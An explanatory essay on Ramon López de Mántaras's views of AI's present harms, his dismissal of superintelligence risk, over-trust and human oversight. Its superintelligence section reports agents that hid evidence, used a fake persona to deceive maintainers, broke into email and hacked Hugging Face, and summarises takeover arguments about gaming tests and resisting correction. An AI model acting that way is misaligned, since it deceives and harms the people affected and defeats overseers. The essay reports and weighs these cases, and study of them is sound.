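# Ramon López de Mántaras on the present harms and ethics of AI

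## What does López de Mántaras say the real dangers of AI are, and why does he set superintelligence aside?

Ramon López de Mántaras is a Spanish computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the mid-1970s. He founded and once directed the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (IIIA) at the CSIC, Spain's national research council, where he is now an emeritus research professor. He holds doctorates in physics and computer science, and the CV attached to his lecture *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?* ("Is Artificial Intelligence Really Intelligent?") lists more than 300 scientific papers, two popular books and Spain's 2018 national research prize for mathematics and information technology. In March 2017 he and the AI researcher Luc Steels launched the Barcelona Declaration, a code of conduct for AI in Europe. He now researches how machines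 might learn cause-and-effect relations.

Since at least 2018, López de Mántaras has argued in essays, interviews and lectures for the general public that the dangers of AI that deserve attention are those already present, such as mass surveillance, manipulation, biased algorithms and autonomous weapons, not a future superintelligence that escapes human control. He considers that scenario so improbable that worrying about it does more harm than good.

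### The kinds of AI he distinguishes

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is a system that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Specific AI does only particular tasks well. López de Mántaras likes to illustrate the difference with a chess program that plays at grandmaster level but cannot play checkers, a much simpler game that a human chess player picks up in minutes. In 2018 he classed every existing AI system as specific, and in 2023 he did the same for the large language models behind ChatGPT.

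He also distinguishes general AI from what the philosopher John Searle called strong AI, a machine that has a mind rather than just simulating one. He writes that any strong AI would have to be general, but that a machine could show general intelligence without experiencing any mental states.

The singularity is a supposed future point at which machines far surpass human intelligence and escape human control.

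López de Mántaras also distinguishes AI systems by how engineers build them. In knowledge-based AI, people write down facts and rules in a formal language, and the program reasons with them. Data-driven AI learns statistical patterns from large amounts of data. Its main kind is deep learning, which uses a network of simple computing units in many layers. The connections between units start with random strengths, and an algorithm adjusts these strengths according to the network's errors on its training examples until they settle. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, is also data-driven. López de Mántaras does not expect data-driven AI to reach generality on its own, and has long favoured hybrids of the two approaches.

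### His statements from 2018 to 2026

*The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence* (2018), by Steels and López de Mántaras, reprints the declaration and explains it. They noted that many people, including Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, saw the main risk of AI as machines that would learn, copy themselves and one day take over. They wrote that this seemed "far-fetched" to researchers in the field, who worried about risks "already upon us". They gave as examples social media algorithms that polarise public debate, opaque systems that filter job applicants or advise on parole, and self-driving cars and weapons for whose actions nobody is clearly accountable.

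The same paper contains an early complaint about scare stories, but the concern then was their effect on AI research. Facebook researchers had trained two programs to negotiate, and the programs drifted into garbled English. Newspapers across Europe reported this as a step towards robot rebellion. Steels and López de Mántaras feared that such coverage, along with inflated promises, would lead to a new "AI winter", a slump in the field after expectations fail.

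The same year, he made the argument for general readers in *The Future of AI*, an essay for BBVA OpenMind. He called the singularity "highly improbable" and wrote that "the true dangers are already here". He listed loss of privacy first, explaining that search engines and phone assistants can infer users' thoughts and feelings from the data users give them. He then listed software errors, unemployment and autonomous weapons. A shorter version for the Valencian science journal *Mètode*, *Towards artificial intelligence* (2018), has no list of present harms. He ended it by reflecting that machines will develop without human bodies or a human upbringing, so their intelligence will be alien to human values and needs. He therefore agreed with the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that no machine should make fully autonomous decisions that call for human wisdom.

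His fullest list dates from July 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Myths and realities of artificial intelligence* (2023), for the magazine *Barcelona Metròpolis*, he named these problems:

- loss of privacy
- manipulation
- mass surveillance and control of citizens
- the autonomy of systems, autonomous weapons above all
- overconfidence in what AI can do
- biased algorithms
- systems that cannot account for their decisions
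- the excessive power of a few large technology companies

He also wrote, as he had not in the 2018 essays, that apocalyptic talk about the long term may be self-serving, a way to distract the public from the problems on this list. López de Mántaras and Brunet (2024), in *¿Qué es la inteligencia artificial?*, repeated the list almost unchanged and stated the underlying idea more bluntly, writing that particular people, not machines, will want to control us.

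In Marisol Sales's *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA* (2023), for which she interviewed him and five other Spanish specialists for the magazine *TELOS*, López de Mántaras says that for the first time in his life he is more pessimistic than optimistic. He blames generative AI and the ease with which anyone can now fake a person or a piece of evidence. He considers generative AI nearly useless to science and cannot see who is gaining from it in practice. His pessimism is not about superintelligence, since he says in the same interview that he sees no advance towards general AI anywhere. The summary of his January 2026 lecture covers privacy, bias, manipulation, disinformation and the responsibility of designers, but does not mention superintelligence.

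### The argument in separate steps

López de Mántaras has never laid out his case as a formal argument, but four claims recur in it:

1. General AI is remote, and superintelligence more so.
2. Machines have no intentions and never will. People are the moral agents, so the danger lies in what people do with machines.
3. The harms that AI causes now are serious.
4. Talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from those harms, and some of those who engage in it may intend this.

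If general AI is remote, or if machines without intentions cannot threaten anyone, a takeover is unlikely. That is a reason to spend little time on the possibility, but not a reason to object when others do. López de Mántaras's objection depends on his claim that the worry is a distraction, which would make it harmful as well as mistaken. That claim becomes much weaker if general AI turns out to be near, because it makes little sense to call a warning about a real danger a distraction.

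### How near is general AI?

He has several reasons for thinking superintelligence is far off. People acquire common sense by living in the world with a body, which is how they know that a string can pull an object but not push it. A program with no body can't learn this way. He also argues that deep learning captures correlations, which run both ways, so it cannot establish that the sunrise makes the rooster crow rather than the reverse. Networks that learn a new task may lose an old one, a fault known as catastrophic forgetting. Nobody knows how to combine perception, reasoning, action and continuous learning in one system. He also told Sales that generative AI needs more and more low-paid workers to label images and clean up outputs, which is not what one would expect if general AI were close.

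In 2018 López de Mántaras argued against the singularity on biological grounds. He said that most brain cells are glial cells, which also process information, and that artificial neural networks leave them out. He therefore saw little foundation for the prediction that a machine would replicate and surpass the brain within twenty or twenty-five years. This is a good argument against reaching superintelligence by copying the brain, but the usual scenario is a machine that repeatedly improves its own intelligence, which doesn't require a model of glial cells. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) trace this scenario to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that such a machine would also become better at improving itself, leading to a rapid cycle.

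His description of current systems as each good at a single task has aged badly. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a counterexample that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in Toronto in November 2026. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude received a difficult challenge. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) It posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's maintainers stood in the way, it hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into a maintainer's email. This agent had a much wider range of abilities than a chess program that cannot play checkers.

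Expert opinion has also shifted. In 2018 Steels and López de Mántaras wrote that researchers found a takeover far-fetched, but this overstated the agreement even then. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey published in 2018 in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability to outcomes as bad as human extinction if AI reached human level. By 2026 the alarm was coming from central figures in the field, including Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team whose 2012 image-recognition network set off the deep learning boom. López de Mántaras himself treats that result as the turning point. At the lectures named after him, Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

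Christiano, who developed the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, gave the main lectures. He told the audience that he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that he put the risk for 2027 alone at about 10%. In a passage that Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as a private citizen has of stopping the US military.

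Other researchers expect slower progress. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for the full automation of work is 2040. Erdil comes closest to López de Mántaras's position in that conversation, but he still gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will outdo every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent, and both think society needs a plan for it. Erdil also expects that within a year AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, an interview from the Covid period, López de Mántaras had listed laundry among the chores that machines lacked the dexterity to do as humans do.

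These forecasts are judgements, and they differ by more than a decade. Some scholars reject the whole chain of reasoning from self-improving machines to human extinction, as *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) does. But to set superintelligence aside, López de Mántaras needs a probability low enough to ignore, not just the possibility that general AI is some way off. The more cautious of the two forecasters gives one chance in five within little more than two years, which is far too high to ignore.

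### Does a machine need intentions to be dangerous?

López de Mántaras wrote in 2023 that AI does not have intentionality and never will. He argued that its behaviour reflects the intentions and biases of the teams that build and deploy it, and that "we are the moral agents, not machines." He and Steels had earlier described what they called an old disease of the field, in which observers read too much into a program's performance and credit it with an aim such as deception, when it only appears deceptive and has no goal to deceive.

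The claim about responsibility holds up well. If a company's software injures someone, "the machine decided" is not an acceptable answer, and nothing in the debate about superintelligence gives a reason to accept it. But the separate claim about danger does not follow. Even if the fake user in the British test only appeared to be deception, with no intention behind it, the maintainers still faced a false witness and a compromised mailbox.

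The case for taking takeover seriously does not depend on machines having minds either. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, people find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a system, so it may end up with an objective they did not intend. Some intermediate steps help with almost any objective, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, since a system cannot achieve its objective once someone switches it off. A capable system would therefore tend to resist correction, whether or not it experiences anything. Christiano gives a more concrete account, in which developers train models to get high scores and a model may get them by gaming the test. López de Mántaras's distinction between general and strong AI allows for such a machine, with general abilities and no inner life.

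One version of his view avoids the difficulty by holding that machines endanger people only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or gullibility, so the remedy is to work on those failings. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They grant that it contains an important truth, because familiar human limits do lie behind many serious risks, but they reply that it becomes empty if every possible accident counts as a human failing. They add that working out which failings matter most still requires studying the catastrophic scenarios.

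López de Mántaras is closer to Hinton's view of superintelligence than his dismissals suggest. They disagree far more about when such machines will arrive than about what they would be like. Hinton told the Toronto audience that being intelligent and wanting what humans want are "two very different things". López de Mántaras wrote in 2018 that future machine intelligences would be alien to human values, and concluded that people should limit what they hand over to them.

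### Present harms and speculative ones

His least disputed claim is that AI already does serious harm. Even Swoboda and colleagues, who reject much of the reasoning around it, do not question it. One may question the line he draws between present and imagined harms, because the events of 2026 fall on both sides of it.

The British test is one such event. Another is the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by a group of OpenAI agents. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the hack in August 2026, and Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, interviewed one of the investigators under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." Neither event was a takeover in Christiano's sense, but both happened, so they count as present harms or near misses. Both also fit the July 2023 list, under the autonomy of systems and overconfidence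 in AI.

Yet these break-ins are also small instances of what the takeover warnings describe, in which a system pursues a task past the limits people set for it. An engineer trying to prevent the next break-in would study the same logs as one worried about loss of control in 2029. This helps López de Mántaras in one respect, because it shows that people can find autonomous systems worrying without speculating about the far future. But it also makes loss of control harder to dismiss as a myth.

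### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics share his suspicion, among them the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the editors of *Nature*. Nobody had tested it until recently, when Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three survey experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

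In each experiment, three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, and a control group read nothing. One group saw only headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, another only headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third only good news. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

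As one would expect, the headlines about extinction raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, whereas it should have fallen if attention were a fixed quantity. Across all the groups in the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

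The one contrary result came from the second experiment, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In the third, larger experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from chance. Together, the three experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make individual readers stop caring about bias or misinformation. However, they tested only a single exposure to five headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

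López de Mántaras could also reply that the distraction that matters may occur in parliaments, ministries and funding agencies, and that he never meant newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, treats this as an open question because the Zurich result is evidence against distraction of individuals but doesn't cover funding, expertise or regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view.

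The evidence on institutions is thinner and does not favour him. Swoboda and colleagues split the distraction argument into the effects it alleges, such as more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives, and laws aimed at future systems. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would crowd out work on present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold, to 25.2 billion dollars, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy debates on tobacco and energy, where they played the risks down. In California, the governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since money spent on cleaning biased data may do nothing to prevent extinction, but they judge the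 argument as a whole "largely unsupported". One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risks, and their examples stop in 2024. Even so, the California case is hard to reconcile with the claim that talk of extinction had come to dominate legislators' attention.

López de Mántaras also raises the possibility that the warnings are made in bad faith. This is somewhat plausible, because a company that warns of godlike machines also advertises its own product. But the warnings invite regulation, and acting on some of them would cost the companies a lot of money. Constantin reports that Christiano, who has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said of AI laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." Companies can also benefit from the opposite message. Nick Clegg, while president of global affairs at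 Meta, one of the large technology companies whose power López de Mántaras wants to curb, said that AI's present problems deserve full attention and that predictions about its future powers are speculative.

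## Why does he warn against trusting systems that do not understand, and can human oversight correct them?

López de Mántaras lists overconfidence in AI among its present harms, and it is the one his technical criticism of the field addresses most directly. In *El traje nuevo de la inteligencia artificial* (2020) ("The New Clothes of Artificial Intelligence"), he wrote that people should fear a present in which they entrust more and more decisions to "stupid machines". The danger he describes is over-trust, or relying on a system more than its reliability warrants.

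### How over-trust comes about

In several articles, López de Mántaras argues that when people hear of a system that does one task very well, they assume it can do almost anything a person can. This inference is fairly safe for people, since a go champion can also tell a cat from a dog, but it fails for a program that can only play go. In *Intel·ligència artificial* (2022), he compares the public to Isaac Newton holding a modern phone. Newton could not explain the phone and might well believe that it also turned lead into gold, because people see no limits in what looks like magic. According to the Spanish innovation foundation Cotec (2026), he still insisted in an April 2025 podcast that people should not forget that AI is software.

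Users who overrate a system stop checking it, so they miss its errors. López de Mántaras and Brunet write that the error rate depends on the problem, the training data and the design of the network, but is never zero.

The errors are also hard to foresee because a deep learning system is a black box, and nobody can tell from its workings why it produced a given output. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may have reacted to a ball, if its training pictures often showed cats with balls. In 2013, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus so slightly that people could not see the change, and a network classified the bus as an ostrich.

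López de Mántaras admits that people cannot always explain their decisions either. But he thinks it is reasonable to ask more of a machine, because people trust one another assuming that others think much as they do, and nobody can assume this of a neural network. He and Steels wanted explanations that justify a result, for example by telling a person why the system gave one answer and not another, which a list of the network's calculations would not do.

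### Competence without comprehension

López de Mántaras has suggested defining present-day AI as "competence without comprehension", Daniel Dennett's phrase for skill at a task without understanding of it. His usual example is a vision system that identifies a person standing in front of a wall but does not know that people cannot walk through walls. He also tells of a user who asked Apple's assistant Siri to put "the following" on a shopping list, and Siri added the words "the following".

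He attributes this lack of understanding to the lack of a body, without which he believes neither written symbols nor the internal states of a neural network can mean anything to a machine. He also argues that deep learning does not grasp cause and effect. His example of the cock and the sunrise, which he credits to the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Adnan Darwiche, rests on simple probability theory.

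Divide the hours around dawn into five-minute intervals. Let X mean that the sun rises in an interval and Y that the cock crows in it. There are two ways to write the probability of both:

P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of a crow given a sunrise. Suppose the sun rises in 10 percent of the intervals and the cock crows in 90 percent of those, so that both events occur together in 9 percent of all intervals. If the cock crows in 12 percent of all intervals, the sun must be rising in 75 percent of those, since 0.12 × 0.75 is also 9 percent. The left side fits a world in which sunrise causes crowing, and the right side fits one in which crowing causes sunrise. Both match the records perfectly, so we cannot tell from the records alone which event causes the other.

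An experiment can show the direction of causation. If someone startles the cock into crowing at random moments, the sun will rise in 10 percent of those intervals, not 75. López de Mántaras's institute used this kind of learning in 2015, when a humanoid robot pressed the keys of a virtual keyboard and learned which finger positions caused which notes. A person who knows the direction can also write it down for the machine.

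In his 2022 and 2023 articles, he overstated the point when he wrote that deep learning can learn only symmetric functions. Correlation is symmetric, but a network that labels photographs computes a function in one direction, from photograph to label. The sound version of his argument applies to a system that passively observes two things occurring together. It applies less well to language models, whose training texts contain many human statements about causes, and even less well to agents that can run an experiment and observe the result.

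### Testing the denial

The 2020 essay tests understanding with a short story about Juan, who has no cash on a Friday night when the only cash machine in his village swallows his card. On the way home he meets a friend, they go to the bar, and he comes home merry. Any reader can work out that the friend probably paid, or that the bar gave Juan credit, and that he won't get his card back before Monday. López de Mántaras wrote that no system could draw such inferences. Today's language models draw them easily. By 2023 he was arguing instead that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure they have common sense, and that predicting the next word could not produce it.

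He had better evidence in his 2024 lecture slides, *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* They describe a test that separates reasoning from recitation by pairing a familiar task with an altered one that needs the same reasoning but is unlikely to be in the training data. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was right 90 percent of the time when judging whether chess openings were legal. When the knights and bishops swapped starting places, its accuracy fell to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This was good evidence that GPT-4 relied heavily on remembered games.

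The mathematics of late 2026 is a much harder test of the same kind, because an unsolved problem has no solution in the training data. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This statement, open since the late 1970s, implies that the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers, has no efficient formula of additions and multiplications. All these proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

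López de Mántaras could reply that these results show only more competence. His slides already list theorem proving among the successes of specific AI, and a proof about waves is little evidence of whether a robot could load a dishwasher. But the results contradict the suggestion that language models only paraphrase what they have retrieved.

He could also cite John Searle's Chinese room argument, which he thinks time has vindicated, but it does not support a warning about errors. In this thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers that nobody can tell from a fluent speaker's. Searle concludes that following rules is not understanding. Even if Searle is right, the room's answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, so the lack of understanding is no reason to expect wrong ones.

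### Does the warning need the denial?

The warning against over-trust holds as long as a system makes errors its users cannot predict, whatever one thinks about machine minds. The image of a school bus misclassified as an ostrich is enough to show that such errors occur. Even a system that understood its task would need checks, just as pilots understand flying and still use checklists.

López de Mántaras says he would prefer a machine translation system that is always fairly good to one that is usually excellent but sometimes dreadful. He would choose the first for its reliability alone, even if both had the same average marks.

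Mathematicians can rely on the 2026 proofs without settling what the model understood, because Lean has checked them. López de Mántaras's slides include a contrasting case from materials science. Two papers in *Nature* in December 2023 announced 2.2 million new materials found with AI and the automated synthesis of 41. Critics soon objected that most of the synthesised materials were misidentified and the rest were already known. Employers, judges and doctors are more like the materials scientists, since no program can check a hiring decision line by line.

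Because the warning is based on the stupidity of machines, it is also easy to abandon once they seem clever. Yet a system that is wrong once in a thousand cases may be harder to supervise than one that is wrong once in ten, because its reviewer gets out of the habit of finding errors.

### Decisions about jobs, parole and benefits

He cites a system that preselected candidates for executive posts and discriminated against women and African Americans. Most of the successful executives in its training data were white men. The system learned this pattern accurately, and a more capable system would have learned it too, so the fault in this case lay in treating past appointments as a guide to merit.

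López de Mántaras misstates the evidence on COMPAS, software that American judges use to assess the risk of reoffending. He writes that it gave African Americans twice the probability of reoffending that it gave white people, but the difference that the journalists Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported in *Machine Bias* (2016) was in the software's errors. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher risk, against about 23 percent of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote the newspaper article that López de Mántaras cites, whose headline disputes the charge of bias. They pointed out that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. If measured reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot satisfy both standards of fairness, so someone has to make a moral choice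 between them.

He and Steels also blamed deep learning for the obscurity of parole decisions, but COMPAS is obscure because the company behind it keeps the formula secret.

The Spanish government's BOSCO program, which is not one of his own examples, shows why the distinction matters. It determines who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The transparency group Civio found that it was refusing some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. In September 2025, after years of litigation, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access. BOSCO applies written rules, so a programmer with the code can find the faulty one. If a neural network made the decision, a rejected applicant would not learn the reason from its millions of published numerical weights. For decisions like these, a simple model that anyone can read may be a better remedy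 than an explanation of a complicated one.

### Can an expert catch the errors?

López de Mántaras and Brunet consider it indispensable that an expert reviews the result and takes responsibility for the final decision in critical uses such as medical diagnosis, weapons and surveillance. This form of human oversight lets the expert overrule the system. They do not want an expert to check everything, since people can correct a machine translation themselves and an advertising system only has to work on average.

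Steels and López de Mántaras gave an encouraging example of people and AI working together in *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*. When looking for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, a pathologist had an error rate of 3.4 percent and a deep learning system had one of 7.5 percent. Together their error rate was 0.52 percent, about 85 percent lower than the pathologist's alone.

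*Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) is the source of these figures and also calls them error rates. Each is 1 minus the area under the ROC curve (AUC), not a rate of misdiagnosis. The curve shows how many cancerous slides a reader catches, and how many healthy ones the reader wrongly flags, as the threshold for calling a slide cancerous changes. The AUC is the probability that the reader finds a random cancerous slide more suspicious than a random healthy one. The pathologist's AUC was 0.966, so the pathologist would rank about 3.4 percent of such pairs in the wrong order.

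The rate of misdiagnosis depends on the threshold for calling a slide cancerous. Chen, Jing and Jackson (2016), in *Identifying Metastases in Sentinel Lymph Nodes with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported an AUC of 0.90 for their system, which missed 4 percent of the cancerous slides and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the healthy ones. Subtracting the AUC from 1 gives 10 percent, which is neither of these error rates. Finding every individual tumour is harder. Liu, Gadepalli and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Cancer Metastases on Gigapixel Pathology Images*, report that a pathologist who attempted an exhaustive search found 73.2 percent of them.

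The experiment was also small. Steels and López de Mántaras refer to several hundred cases, but the test used 130 slides and one pathologist. In 2020 López de Mántaras dismissed a headline about computers beating humans at image recognition, partly because the study behind it had tested one human, and the same objection applies here.

The advantage of combining pathologist and machine also shrank quickly. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists later results on the same test slides. One system reached an AUC of 0.985 by itself, and a group of models from Harvard and MIT reached 0.994, almost the same as pathologist and machine together in 2016.

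The example still shows a useful way to combine people and machines. The pathologist judged the slides independently, and Wang and colleagues merged the two sets of judgements afterwards. This worked because the pathologist and the machine tended to make different mistakes. Suppose a doctor misses 5 percent of cancers and a machine misses 10 percent, and their misses are unrelated. Both will miss the same cancer only 0.5 percent of the time. But if the doctor looks at the machine's result first and always accepts it, the pair will miss 10 percent.

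Experiments show that people tend to favour a machine's answer, a tendency called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received sound advice. The sample is small, but the result suggests that training alone may not solve the problem.

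In 2022 López de Mántaras wrote that people and machines together were outperforming either alone in medical diagnosis and in decision-making generally. The broadest evidence contradicts this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better partner alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used systems that are now obsolete, but with better systems, the AI is more often the better partner.

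In medicine, human oversight may already make results worse for some tasks. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. A physician who overruled this system whenever the two disagreed would usually make the diagnosis worse.

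López de Mántaras and Brunet's demand for expert review is therefore stronger as a rule about responsibility than as a way to reduce errors. A patient needs someone who can answer for a decision, however accurate the machine is. For the review to catch errors as well, the expert should have information the machine lacks or reach a judgement before seeing the machine's.

### Does delegating writing delegate thinking?

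Oversight also requires reviewers to keep their own skills. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients found to have at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before its introduction to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop.

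López de Mántaras has a similar worry about writing. Forgenex's *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026), a company blog's adaptation of a ComputerWorld interview, quotes him saying that "writing is thinking" and that people who delegate it to ChatGPT delegate their ability to think. He adds that studies already show the effect on students. His 2024 slides quote a passage arguing that writing produces ideas people would not otherwise have, so those who write less may let their mental abilities weaken.

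The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. These results fit López de Mántaras's claim that people who write with ChatGPT do less of the thinking. They do not show that the participants became less able to think. Also, only 18 people returned for the fourth session, in which the researchers switched the conditions.

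Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested ability more directly, though in mathematics, with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher on the practice problems than those who practised without AI, but 17 percent lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Other students used a version that gave hints designed by teachers and held back the answers, and they did about as well on the exam as those who had practised without AI.

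## What does he say about surveillance, manipulation, weapons and work?

In the 2026 interview that Forgenex adapted, López de Mántaras says that nobody should build lethal autonomous weapons or use AI for mass surveillance of citizens or to manipulate information. He adds that "all red lines have already been crossed for business". The interview was prompted by an award from Galicia's computer engineers, which he received on 12 June, according to CiTIUS, a research centre whose scientific committee he chairs. He draws no red line on work, the subject on which his emphasis has changed the most.

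### Surveillance

His most detailed remarks on surveillance date from the Covid period. In *A good artificial intelligence system would anticipate the outbreak*, he said that mobile phone data could reveal a new epidemic weeks early. But he warned that even anonymous statistics about a population start from the location of each phone, and whoever collects those locations centrally could use them for surveillance or profit. He preferred a decentralised system in which each phone uses Bluetooth to detect which other phones have been nearby, and its owner decides whether to share the data. For cities, he accepted sensors that track the flow of vehicles and pedestrians, but wanted to rule out cameras that read number plates or detect faces.

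Events in Singapore and in England and Wales supported him. Singapore's contact-tracing system let the government decode people's contact records. In January 2021 ministers admitted that the police could use these records in criminal investigations, although ministers had promised to use them only against the virus. England and Wales chose a decentralised app. In *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app*, Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021) used two methods to estimate how many infections it prevented in its first three months, and got about 284,000 and 594,000.

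In his 2020 essay, López de Mántaras called the use of face recognition a complete failure of prudence and ethics because image recognition is fragile. Even a very accurate system can produce mostly false alarms when it searches a crowd for a few people. Suppose cameras scan 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are wanted by the police, and the software recognises 99 percent of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 wanted people and about 1,000 others, so only about 9 percent of the people it flags are wanted.

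Some police systems now do much better than this. In its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025), London's Metropolitan Police counted 962 arrests and ten false alerts in a year when it scanned more than three million faces. At that rate, a million scans would produce about three false alerts, not 1,000. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, which deserves investigation, though ten cases are too few to measure a bias. The case for police use is that these arrests took dangerous people off the street, many of them wanted for violence against women and girls. Officers look at each match before acting on it, and the system deletes the facial data of passers-by who match nobody.

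The London figures weaken the 2020 argument but not the 2026 red line. Mass surveillance becomes more dangerous as the software improves, because a camera that can reliably pick a burglar out of a crowd can pick out a protester just as well. In London, rules about whose face goes on the watchlist prevent this, but a later government can change those rules and keep using the same cameras.

The technology writer Marta Peirano said on the podcast El hilo in March 2026 that American immigration agents use software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to map where they are likely to find people they can deport. She said the agents then hold a phone to the faces of those they detain to check them against a list, and that the raids had also caught American citizens. Palantir's software makes traffic, health, bank and other records searchable together. Governments once had more of this material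 than their analysts could read, but a language model can go through it as it arrives. Peirano also claimed that the agents use Anthropic's model Claude. She offered little evidence for this, but her general point does not depend on which model they use. Watching a whole population used to require an enormous staff, and the cost of that staff protected people who had no other protection.

### Manipulation and fakes

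López de Mántaras told Sales in 2023 that many people had given up their privacy years earlier, when they began to use supposedly free services that profile their tastes and are designed to hook them. He also sees these services as tools for manipulation. In 2018, he and Steels criticised polarising social media algorithms and warned about bots, automated accounts that can pass for people.

Experiments on feed ranking have given mixed results. For three months around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of the algorithm's order. They report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that this did not measurably reduce polarisation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in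 algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days they moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,200 X users. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. So ranking can affect hostility, but switching off the algorithm may not reduce it.

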